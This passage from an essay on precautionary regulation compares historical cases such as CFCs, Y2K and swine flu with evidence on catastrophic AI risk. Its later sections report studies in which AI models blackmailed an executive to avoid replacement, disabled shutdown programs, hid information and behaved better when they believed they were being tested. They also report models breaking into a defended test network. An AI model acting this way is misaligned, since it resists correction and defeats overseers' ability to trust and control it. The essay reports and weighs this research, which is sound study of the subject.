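This is why people arguing about Y2K keep returning to Italy, Russia and small firms, and why it matters so much whether those countries and firms had really done nothing. A country that benefited from repairs made by others belongs in the first calculation, not the second.

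Better records could have settled much of the dispute. Investigators needed to know what faults engineers had found in a random sample of systems, and what those faults would have done if left alone. Kraft's count of its controllers is a small example of this kind of record. Investigators also needed a full list of the faults that occurred in 2000 at a sample of firms that had made no repairs, including faults fixed within the hour. Finally, they needed spending figures that separated repairs from inspections that found nothing and from new equipment that the buyer wanted anyway.

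After the deadline, organisations could also have measured the damage their Y2K repairs had prevented, which is seldom possible with other warnings. They could have kept copies of their old software, run them on spare computers with the date set to 2000, and recorded what broke. Engineers had done this before the deadline to find faults. Linking several old systems would even have tested, on a small scale, whether failures spread.

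Hardly anyone studied whether the money had been needed. Australia's 17-page official account did not compare costs and benefits. The National Research Council had planned its Air Force study expecting major failures, and found that their absence discouraged others from doing research. The International Y2K Cooperation Center arranged to close on 1 March 2000, two weeks after publishing a final report in which it wrote that the full extent of the threat "will never be known".

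## How often do governments act before harm, and how often are such warnings wrong?

The ozone, DNA, reactor and Y2K cases show that governments can act before anyone observes the harm, but not how often they do. People remember and study these cases largely because officials acted. Studying only cases where the result of interest occurred is an error researchers call selection on the outcome.

### Why four famous cases cannot give a rate

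*How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes, 1990) illustrates the error. Scholars had noticed that Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico all grew fast while their governments kept trade unions weak, and concluded that weak unions helped growth. Geddes scored how governments treated unions in a much wider set of developing countries and compared the scores with growth from 1960 to 1982. Slow-growing countries had repressed their unions just as often, and differences in repression accounted for only 7% of the variation in growth.

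A warning from recognised experts does not always lead governments to act quickly, even though experts gave the warning in all four precautionary cases. Recognised experts also warned about cigarettes, and governments took well over a decade to do much about them.

A fair sample would start from warnings, whether or not officials acted on them. A researcher would list every warning that met some standard when it was made, such as publication in a scientific journal, and draw some at random. The researcher would check whether officials acted and whether the danger was real only after drawing the sample. The sample would include all four combinations in this table, including many warnings in the bottom row that almost everyone has forgotten.

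| | The danger was real | The danger was not real |
|---|---|---|
| Officials acted early | CFCs | Swine flu, 1976 |
| Officials did not act early | Tobacco | Coffee as a cause of pancreatic cancer |

Nobody seems to have built exactly this sample, but Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues came fairly close in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States* (2005). To find out which side regulates more strictly, they collected 11,992 mentions of risks from 403 published lists. Merging duplicates and dropping mentions from other regions left 2,878 risks, from which they drew 100 at random. Compiling the list alone took a full-time researcher and six assistants about a year. The random sample showed no significant difference overall between 1970 and 2004, though Europe had become modestly stricter since about 1990. Earlier writers, relying on prominent cases, had argued that one side or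 the other was clearly more cautious. The team compared how strict the rules were, not whether they came before harm, so their work doesn't show how often governments act before harm.

### Good warnings, late responses

Some well-documented warnings did not lead to timely action. These cases are also chosen for their outcome, but they help show what can block a response when the evidence is good.

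American steamboat boilers often exploded in the early nineteenth century. In the 1830s the Franklin Institute, an engineering society in Philadelphia, tested boilers with federal money and proposed detailed safety rules. Many members of Congress doubted that the government should interfere with private business. In April 1838 the boilers of the *Moselle* exploded at Cincinnati, killing about 150 people. Congress passed a law that summer. The law required inspections but did not define a safe boiler, and local judges chose the inspectors. Congress required pressure tests and licensed engineers in 1852, 33 days after at least 70 people died on the *Henry Clay*. Congress created a central inspection service only in 1871, six years after an explosion on the *Sultana* killed an estimated 1,700 people.

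Officials had a huge amount of incident data on tobacco. British and American researchers reported in 1950 that lung cancer patients were far more likely than other patients to be heavy smokers. American deaths from lung cancer rose from about 18,000 in 1950 to 41,000 in 1962. The US Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer in men, and Congress required a mild warning on packets from 1966. The FDA did not get general authority over cigarettes until 2009. The evidence against tobacco was much stronger than the evidence American agencies had against CFC sprays in 1976. But tobacco companies paid for research and publicity meant to keep the question open, millions of voters were addicted, and members of Congress from tobacco-growing states defended the crop.

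Climate change is a closer match for ozone. In 1979, three years after its report on CFCs, the National Academy of Sciences estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the world by 1.5 to 4.5°C. As with ozone, officials had a well-understood mechanism and a range of projections, but nobody could yet detect the effect with confidence. The projection has held up well. In 2021 the UN's climate panel gave a best estimate of 3°C, the middle of the 1979 range. Yet the climate treaty of 1992 set no binding limits on emissions. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set limits only for industrial countries, and the United States never ratified it. Global yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have roughly doubled since 1979.

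Cost explains much more of the difference in how governments treated CFCs and carbon dioxide than the quality of the evidence does. Spray cans were easy to replace and few companies made CFCs, but fossil fuels supplied most of the world's energy, and nearly every company and household used them.

NASA decided in a single night to launch the space shuttle Challenger. On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch the next morning. Rubber rings sealed the booster joints, and hot gas had damaged some of them on earlier flights. The engineers thought cold made the rubber too stiff to seal properly, and the forecast was far below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest launch so far. NASA's managers objected that damage had also occurred on warm days. Thiokol's managers then withdrew the advice, and the shuttle broke apart 73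 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

The argument that night was partly about a sample selected on the outcome. The discussion of temperature concentrated on flights with damaged rings, and those had occurred at anything from 53 to 75°F, with no obvious pattern. The presidential commission that investigated the accident added the flights without damage. Rings had been damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include all four of the coldest was about one in 300:

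(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) ÷ (24 × 23 × 22 × 21) ≈ 0.003

The evidence for a link with cold was therefore already in NASA's records. Contractors normally had to show that it was safe to launch, but that night the engineers felt they had to prove it was unsafe.

### Chernobyl and the disasters that produced no treaty

A reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government admitted it only two days later, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. On 26 September, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted two conventions. One obliges a country to warn others promptly of an accident that could spread radiation across borders, and the other sets terms for requesting and giving emergency help. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a list from a research group that studies the future of AI, puts the deaths in the first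 three months at about 30. It also cites a disputed World Health Organization estimate of about 9,000 later deaths from cancer.

Governments could move quickly because negotiators could start from voluntary guidelines the IAEA had published on emergency help in 1984 and on reporting accidents in 1985. The Soviet Union was already an IAEA member. The fallout had landed on many countries at once, and nobody could dispute where it had come from. But the conventions covered only what governments should do after an accident. A convention on building and running nuclear plants safely followed only in 1994.

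Other disasters led to less international regulation. The Three Mile Island accident, whose damage stayed inside the United States, changed American rules but produced no treaty. The 2011 Fukushima accident received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl, and the IAEA's members responded with a non-binding action plan. The Ebola epidemic that began in West Africa in 2014 brought many calls for better coordination but no new treaty. Covid-19 did lead to a pandemic agreement, which countries adopted in 2025, without the United States, after more than three years of talks.

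A disaster can also turn people against something that did not cause it. AI Impacts lists mad cow disease among the events that hardened European opinion against genetically modified crops in the late 1990s, though the disease had nothing to do with those crops. People also tend to overestimate the influence of disasters in hindsight. The same list attributes the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer to the discovery of the ozone hole, but countries adopted the convention before the British team published its finding.

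### Were the other early agreements easy?

Governments have acted early on several other dangers. In the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, banned military bases and nuclear explosions from a continent where nobody had fought a war. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons from orbit before either superpower had stationed any there. In 1995 governments agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before armies had widely adopted them. In 1998 NASA set out to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across, though none that large has hit Earth in recorded history. In 2011 it announced that it had met this goal.

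These steps required little sacrifice. The Antarctic Treaty froze countries' claims to territory without requiring any country to give them up. The superpowers kept their missiles on the ground, which were cheaper and easier to control than bombs in orbit. Armies kept the lasers they used for measuring distance and aiming. The asteroid survey restricted nobody and cost a few million dollars a year in its first decade.

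More than a hundred countries eventually joined the 1972 convention against biological weapons, and none now openly has a programme. But *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, an AI Impacts survey of technologies that societies have held back, notes that the Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its programme. The survey also covers human cloning and geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate). It concludes that effective bans on frightening technologies are possible but take a concerted effort.

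Low cost therefore explains many early agreements, but not the Montreal Protocol, under which companies accepted deep cuts in a profitable product before they had cheap replacements.

### How many alarms were false?

Critics of precaution argue that it leads governments to regulate many dangers that do not exist. The editors of the European Environment Agency's 2001 volume, *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, invited industry to send examples of this but received none they thought suitable. *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) then looked for such cases.

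The researchers searched books, articles and websites for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 alleged false alarms, most of them from a handful of books. A case counted as a regulatory false positive only if officials had taken regulatory action against the suspected risk and later science had shown with "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the risk did not exist. The researchers relied first on reviews by international bodies, then on national ones, and then on the scientific literature.

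Two of the three researchers later published the whole list, as Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. Counting its entries gives these totals:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Officials never regulated | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
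| Reducing the risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Regulatory false positive | 4 | Swine flu, 1976 |

The other three false positives were a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, American reluctance to allow food irradiation, and the planting of extra maize in 1971 to guard against a crop disease that did much less damage than expected. The 28 real risks included global warming and the destruction of the ozone layer, which critics had both called false alarms in the 1990s.

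Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomed the idea of counting false alarms but objected to how the team decided which risks were real. According to Cox, the team treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and statistical associations as proven causes. For example, it classed dioxin as a real danger partly because regulators assumed that children would swallow contaminated soil. Under such criteria, a risk that does not exist could still count as real, which might explain why the team found so few false alarms.

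The published list gives this objection some support. It classes monosodium glutamate, a common flavouring, as a real risk, although the FDA considers it generally safe. It also errs in the other direction, treating BSE and the human disease it causes as unsettled, although that disease has killed more than 170 people in Britain.

Requiring high confidence that a risk does not exist matters even more, because scientists rarely reach that level of confidence. At the time, the World Health Organization's cancer agency had placed only one substance in its "probably not carcinogenic" class. Without the cases that nobody regulated and those that the team set aside for other reasons, 64 remain, and the four false positives are 6% of them. If half of the 32 unsettled risks turned out not to exist, and officials had regulated all of those, the share would rise to 31%.

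The researchers started from critics' complaints instead of a list of rules, so neither percentage is the rate at which precautionary rules prove mistaken. Critics presumably chose the examples that looked worst for regulators, yet many involved real dangers. Critics also missed some cases. The 88 don't include the NIH's strict 1976 rules on recombinant DNA, which arguably meet the definition of a false positive, at least for the standard laboratory bacterium. They also don't include Y2K, which was outside the study's field of health and the environment. Hansen and colleagues concluded that worries about false positives are not a reasonable argument against precaution. Their evidence supports the narrower conclusion that many of the best-known examples of over-regulation are weak.

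A false alarm can also do harm. In January 1976 a new strain of flu, similar to the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918–19, made twelve soldiers ill at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one died. President Ford's experts voted unanimously to vaccinate the whole country. The flu never returned, but about 40 million people had received the vaccine by December, when officials stopped the programme because some were developing Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By then officials had reports of 107 cases, six of them fatal. The syndrome affected one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million others.

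Hansen and Tickner doubt that the decision was wrong given the evidence officials had, and a simple calculation partly supports them. The programme's budget was $135 million, and the flu pandemic of 1968 had cost the country about $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented all of a similar loss, the money was worth spending as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about 3.5%. If it could have prevented half, the chance had to be above about 7%. A warning can therefore be worth acting on even if it is probably false. But the calculation does not justify giving the injections immediately. One adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the flu reappeared, which would have avoided nearly all of the injuries. Others, including the head of the government's disease control centre, thought distribution would then take too long, and the advisers hardly discussed the idea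 at their formal meeting.

The source of a warning may help officials judge it. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* describes a book in which the sociologist Allan Mazur used decades of later research to assess 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971. An earlier researcher chose the cases because they were controversial, which makes the sample fairer than a list of alleged mistakes. Mazur found that warnings from scientists doing conventional work at orthodox institutions were true more than twice as often as warnings from government officials or citizen advocates. However, the sample is small and omits warnings that never reached the press.

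### Will AI agreements have to wait for a crisis?

Some people who work on AI policy expect governments to cooperate only after a "warning shot", a disaster bad enough to frighten them but not to end civilisation. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) make a careful version of this argument in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the British policy institute Chatham House. They do not want a crisis, but they think rapid progress on binding international rules may be impossible until the consequences of inaction become too serious to ignore.

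Most of their reasons concern incentives. The United States and China each hope that advanced AI will give them a lasting advantage. American leaders see little reason to restrict their own companies by treaty, and China will not let outsiders inspect its most important models. Other countries want access to the technology and fear losing investment if they regulate strictly. International bodies cannot enforce rules, and national regulators depend on companies for information. Britain gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million over two years, which Wilkinson and colleagues estimate is less than the leading laboratories spend in a week. Governments also disagree about basic facts, including how dangerous AI is.

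They argue that a crisis could change this by forcing quick decisions and weakening those who usually block them. Their examples include Chernobyl, the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017, and the financial crisis of 2007–08, after which governments tightened bank regulation. They admit that crises have not reliably produced good rules, and that the opportunity passes as attention moves elsewhere. They therefore want governments to prepare draft treaties, procedures for shutting down models, and agencies with the authority to respond. The IAEA's guidelines from before Chernobyl are a good precedent for this.

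Their history is weaker support for the claim that a crisis is necessary. Their three detailed case studies, of the financial crisis, WannaCry and Covid-19, all begin with a crisis, so they cannot show how often governments reach agreement without one. Countries agreed to the Antarctic and Outer Space treaties without first having a disaster of the kind the treaties were meant to prevent, and the 1987 target date for a treaty on CFCs was set before news of the ozone hole. The argument from incentives is more convincing, because most of the early agreements required their members to give up little, and a limit on advanced AI could require the leading countries to give up a great deal. But that argument applies only to binding agreements between countries, and the NIH restricted DNA research and the United States licensed reactors without waiting for other countries to agree.

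An AI disaster might also be a poor basis for a treaty. The fallout from Chernobyl could be traced to a single reactor, but after a market crash or a power failure, investigators might argue for months over whether to blame an AI model, the company that deployed it or someone who misused it. If governments preferred different answers, the disaster could deepen the disagreement that had prevented a treaty.

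## Does the evidence for catastrophic AI risk resemble the evidence in these cases?

Some of the evidence does, but different AI dangers resemble different precedents. Researchers can test many of the steps people might take to attack computer networks or make biological weapons with AI, and attackers have already taken some of those steps. Loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it, is harder to study. The evidence for it is mostly troubling behaviour in laboratory tests and arguments about what more capable systems might do.

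More than 100 independent experts reviewed both dangers in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026. They describe an "evidence dilemma": AI improves quickly but evidence about its risks arrives slowly, so early rules may be useless or harmful, and late ones may leave people exposed. The experts had solid evidence of some present harms, such as those from AI-generated media. For dangers from future systems, they relied on modelling, laboratory studies and theory, much as the American task force on CFCs did in 1975. They considered only evidence published before December 2025, and newer tests have made some of their findings out of date.

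### Can AI break into a defended network?

An intruder who wants to damage a company has to get into its network, move between computers, take over the accounts that control them and then do the damage. The experts found that AI could help with many of these steps, but they concluded that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences" (TechInformed, *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans*). The systems issued irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from simple mistakes.

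That conclusion soon went out of date. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder practice networks. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes how two OpenAI models broke into the hardest of them, which had stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in.

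Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. According to Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, an American security firm helped to build the range, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped to review its design. The models started with one computer on the network and no passwords for the company's systems. AISI told them only to gain administrative control of the research section. They formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools.

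GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12. The five hours in the headline presumably refer to its fastest run. Luck is a poor explanation for this record, because if every run has the same probability *p* of success, the chance of 12 successes in a row is *p*¹², which is below 5% for any *p* under about 78%.

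This was the same kind of demonstration as Chrysler's in 1997, when the company turned its factory clocks forward to see what would break. It also had some features of a worst-case experiment, because AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and no security staff were watching for intruders. An important Windows protection was off, and a misconfigured router let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines.

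Other features made the test harder than a real attack. Many companies have old equipment and careless users, which give attackers openings that Zero Energy lacked. AISI also thought that a bigger budget or a human helper could improve the results. The test shows that AI can defeat serious automated defences, but not how often it would succeed against a company whose staff were actively defending it.

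### The attacks of autumn 2026

On 3 November 2026 the head of the NCSC, Richard Horne, warned of an "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents over the coming months. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that officials pointed to the large number of software flaws that companies were finding and fixing with AI. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploited such flaws.

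Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. In *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, Martin (2026) explains that attackers were combining cheap open models with software that lets AI agents carry out intrusions. One such program, Artex, was reportedly used in a breach at the European Commission in October. The FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

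American officials had no incident data like these when they restricted CFC sprays and recombinant DNA. But the incidents are of a familiar kind. The NCSC found that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The tools were also easy to detect, and helped attackers mainly by making attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* had also warned that a recorded increase in attacks may partly reflect better detection.

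More attacks can raise the risk of serious harm even if none is clever. Suppose one breach in 10,000 disrupts an essential service. With 1,000 breaches a year, that happens about once a decade, and with 10,000 it happens about once a year. Nobody knows the real proportion, and disruption is far less severe than mass death. To kill large numbers of people, attackers would have to reach something like the controls of a power grid or water supply, defeat the safety equipment, and keep the damage going while engineers tried to repair it. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) projects AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. That would cover the first of these steps, but it is not an estimate of casualties.

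Y2K is the closest precedent for this evidence. In both cases engineers demonstrated that individual systems would fail, but the spread of those failures through society remained a projection. The remedy is also similar, because owners can repair their own systems without giving up the technology. However, the Y2K fault came once, on a known date, whereas attackers look for whatever the owner forgot to repair and can try again if they fail.

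### How much can AI help a novice make a biological weapon?

To cause mass deaths with a biological weapon, someone has to want to do it, learn how, obtain materials and equipment, carry out the laboratory work and release the agent. We know from natural pandemics that a pathogen can kill millions, but nobody knows how much AI raises the chance that a malicious person completes these steps. Officials were in a similar position with reactors in the 1950s, when doctors understood radiation injuries but engineers could not say how often radioactive material would escape.

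AI models have performed well on written tests and have helped novices do much better on them. One OpenAI model beat 94% of specialists at solving problems with virology procedures, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with access to language models had an accuracy of over 17% on computer-based biology tasks, compared with about 5% for those who had only the internet. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons.

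Laboratory work is a more demanding test. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and to leading chatbots with the safety filters off, and gave the other 76 the internet alone. For eight weeks the participants worked without human guidance in an equipped laboratory, on tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus common in gene therapy as a harmless stand-in.

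Four people with chatbots (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) without. With so few successes, the results were compatible with anything from a large reduction in the completion rate to a 2.6-fold increase, which would have raised 6.6% to about 17%. But the chatbot group had a higher completion rate at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that a chatbot made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though their range included no benefit.

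Many people took the result as evidence that laboratory work depends on "tacit knowledge", skill that comes only from practice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) offers another explanation, based on the participants' notebooks and chat records. In one task, participants had to choose pieces of DNA from a collection and then join them. The original analysis counted 56 people in the chatbot group as having requested the right pieces, of whom only 12 (21%) succeeded. But 27 people had used the wrong pieces in their last attempt, and four more had used the wrong method. Only 29 could have succeeded, so the success rate at the hands-on stage may have been as high as 41%.

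This reassuring result may already be out of date, because much of the trouble came from bad advice and 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. If all 60 people who requested materials had received correct advice and 41% had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That figure is probably too high, since the people who spotted the right pieces in 2025 may also have been better at laboratory work.

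The trial is nevertheless the nearest equivalent in AI research to the polyoma experiments of the 1970s. The filters were off and the laboratory was stocked, so any danger had a fair chance to appear and a negative result could have been reassuring. But the trial could not rule out a 2.6-fold benefit from the chatbot, whereas the polyoma experiments found a ten-million-fold drop in infectiousness, which left a wide margin for error. AI companies have also released better models since the trial, while the mouse virus stayed the same after it was tested.

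A study of novices also does not cover everyone who might misuse AI. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases in which scientists had used its chatbot for worrying biological research (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). These cases show that trained people ask for such help, but they are not records of an attack. Biologists also disagree about how much a lack of experience protects against misuse. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. Others think that the need for equipment, restricted materials and complicated procedures still stops most novices.

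Nobody can settle the disagreement by testing the whole chain, because treaties and national laws forbid it, so researchers use harmless substitutes. For example, OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.2 included a simulated laboratory in which the model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms (Turner, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, 2026). An earlier review, *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026), examines how far such measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk. That estimate would also require knowing how many people want to cause a pandemic and how likely they are to be caught, which no test of a model can measure.

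### Have models acted against instructions?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities needed to escape human control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working without supervision. Much of the evidence for concern about future systems comes from experiments in which researchers give a model a task and a reason to misbehave.

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic put 16 models from several companies in charge of email at invented firms. In the best-known scenario, the model read emails showing that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. Telling the models not to use personal information this way made the threats less frequent but did not stop them. The researchers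 had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, and they knew of no such behaviour in real use.

In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025), of the non-profit Palisade Research, tested whether AI models would allow themselves to be shut down. They gave models a series of simple problems and told them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Some models disabled the shutdown program, in up to 97% of runs under some conditions, and some did so even when instructed to allow the shutdown.

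Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind thought Palisade's instructions were ambiguous, because a model could not both finish the problems and let the computer turn off. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), they made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority, and the models they tested stopped interfering. Palisade's later tests with clearer wording still found some interference, so ambiguity probably explains much of the behaviour but not all of it. A model that disables its off switch because it misunderstood an instruction can still be dangerous, but a misunderstanding may be easier to fix.

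In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a joint study by OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, Schoen and colleagues (2025) taught a model called o3 rules against secretly breaking instructions or hiding information. Across 26 kinds of test, the rate of this behaviour fell from 13% to 0.4%. But after training, the model's written reasoning also included more statements that it was probably being tested, and further experiments showed that this awareness accounted for some of the improvement.

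Summerfield and colleagues at AISI criticised this research more broadly in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), comparing it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language, when researchers read too much into striking anecdotes. They called for clearer hypotheses, proper comparison conditions and less talk of what models "want". The shutdown dispute shows why comparison conditions matter, since a small change in wording altered the result.

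### Could a good test result have lowered the concern?

The polyoma experiments could have found a hazard or found none, and the mice could not tell that they were in an experiment. Tests of AI behaviour lack this second advantage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models distinguish tests from real use more often than they did a year earlier, and that they find loopholes in the tests. In Anthropic's email experiment, Claude Opus 4 made the threat in about 55% of runs where it wrote that the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was in a test.

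A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that a model would evade control in real use, and that a test would expose 90% of such models. If the model passes, the chance falls to about 4%:

(0.3 × 0.1) ÷ (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7) ≈ 0.04

If dangerous models usually recognise the test, so that it exposes only 20% of them, a pass lowers the chance only to about 26%:

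(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7) ≈ 0.26

When researchers search for a scenario in which an AI model misbehaves, they can show that the misbehaviour is possible but not how often it would happen in ordinary use. Y2K clock tests had the same limitation, but engineers could read the faulty line of code and knew the date on which it would run. Researchers still understand the inner workings of AI models poorly, so they usually cannot inspect a model in the same way to check whether an odd result in one scenario will appear in others.

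Some tests can still be reassuring. The clearer shutdown instructions were a real test of whether a simple explanation was enough, and for several models it was. Tests of ability may be more useful than tests of behaviour, because a model that cannot carry out a long plan is unlikely to escape however it behaves. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure at Zero Energy was reassuring for this reason, if the model was trying its best.

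That kind of reassurance is weakening. The judgement that AI systems lack the abilities needed to escape control was based on evidence that is now a year old. When AISI asked GPT-6.2 Astra to take over a defended network built for the test, it worked for hours without help and succeeded. An AI system might need that ability to escape control, but the result is not evidence that Astra would try to escape, because it was doing what AISI had asked.

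### What do experts and forecasters expect?

Researchers have no way to calculate the risk of losing control of AI, so they have asked people for their opinions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction or a similarly terrible outcome at 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. The higher figure came from a question about failing to control advanced AI. Only about 15% of those invited took part, and people who know how to build AI are not necessarily good at forecasting its effects.

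A forecasting tournament in 2022 produced lower numbers. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (*Forecasting Existential Risks*, 2023) asked specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 3% among specialists and 0.38% among superforecasters. Months of discussion, with prizes for persuasive arguments, did little to narrow the gap.

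An eightfold disagreement is not unusual for a new hazard. In 1976 the National Academy of Sciences gave a tenfold range for ozone loss. But that range came from errors in measurable quantities, so scientists could narrow it with better measurements. The AI figures are more like the Atomic Energy Commission's 1950s poll of reactor specialists, which collected guesses that nobody could check.

Reactor engineers later improved on that poll by estimating how often each part fails. There is no accepted list of the parts that would have to fail before people lost control of AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still names assessing loss-of-control risk as a research topic.

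Forecasts of what AI can do are easier to check, and many have been too low. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd checked 18 months of these forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. AI specialists had expected too little progress, and superforecasters and the public had expected even less. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected more progress than most, but he forecast that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. By September they had reached 94%.

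This record is a reason to expect dangerous abilities sooner than the typical forecast implies, and to be careful with the superforecasters' 0.38% if they gave a low figure partly because they expected slow progress. It does not show that the higher estimates of catastrophe are right, because forecasters who underestimate how fast AI improves may still be right that people will control it. Nobody can score forecasts of extinction in the same way, because nobody would be alive to score a correct one.

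### The precedents and AI side by side

The table compares the evidence officials had when they acted in the earlier cases with the evidence they have now for AI. The years mark the main decision in each case, except for reactors and Y2K, where they mark an important point in the debate.

| Evidence | CFCs, 1976 | Recombinant DNA, 1976 | Reactors, 1957 | Y2K, 1998 | AI misuse, 2026 | Loss of control, 2026 |
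|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A causal chain testable step by step | Mostly | Partly; effect of foreign genes unknown | Partly; no safe test of a full accident | Yes for single systems, hardly for spread | Partly; the final steps are illegal or too dangerous | Few steps, and no agreed chain |
| A measurable early sign | CFCs in the air, but no detectable ozone loss | None | Small accidents | Date errors since the late 1980s | More AI-assisted attacks; rising test scores | Misbehaviour in tests |
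| A numerical estimate with a range | 2–20% of ozone lost | None | Up to 3,400 deaths; odds guessed | None agreed for a general breakdown | None agreed for mass deaths | Opinions, from about 0.4% to 10% |
| A demonstration or worst-case experiment | Reactions in the laboratory | Polyoma tests, but only in 1979 | None of a large release | Clock tests | Zero Energy; laboratory trial with novices | Artificial scenarios |
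| Agreement among experts | Good on the mechanism, less on urgency | Broad support for caution, with notable dissent | Good on injuries, poor on odds | Good on the fault, poor on its spread | Good on cyberattacks, poor on biology | Poor |
| A known date | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| A cheap substitute or repair | Yes, for most sprays | Weakened bacteria and safer laboratories | Containment buildings, at some cost | Repairs, cheap for each system but not in total | Known security practice; filters on models | None agreed |

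No precedent had everything on the list, and officials restricted recombinant DNA with less evidence than they now have about AI misuse. The evidence for loss of control most resembles the DNA evidence of 1974. In both cases, respected scientists could describe a route to disaster but not say whether an important step would ever happen. Biologists could soon find out by asking specialists in gut infections and testing the bacteria in mice, but researchers have no comparable test for an AI system that nobody has built.

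### Why the precedents may apply

Supporters of early action can point out that uncertainty about the size of a danger did not stop officials in the past. American agencies restricted CFC sprays even though the Academy's estimates of the danger spanned a tenfold range. For AI cyberattacks, officials now have evidence that AI can carry them out, records of actual attacks, and known fixes. For CFC sprays, they had a known fix and, if laboratory chemistry counts, evidence that CFCs could cause harm, but no record of actual harm.

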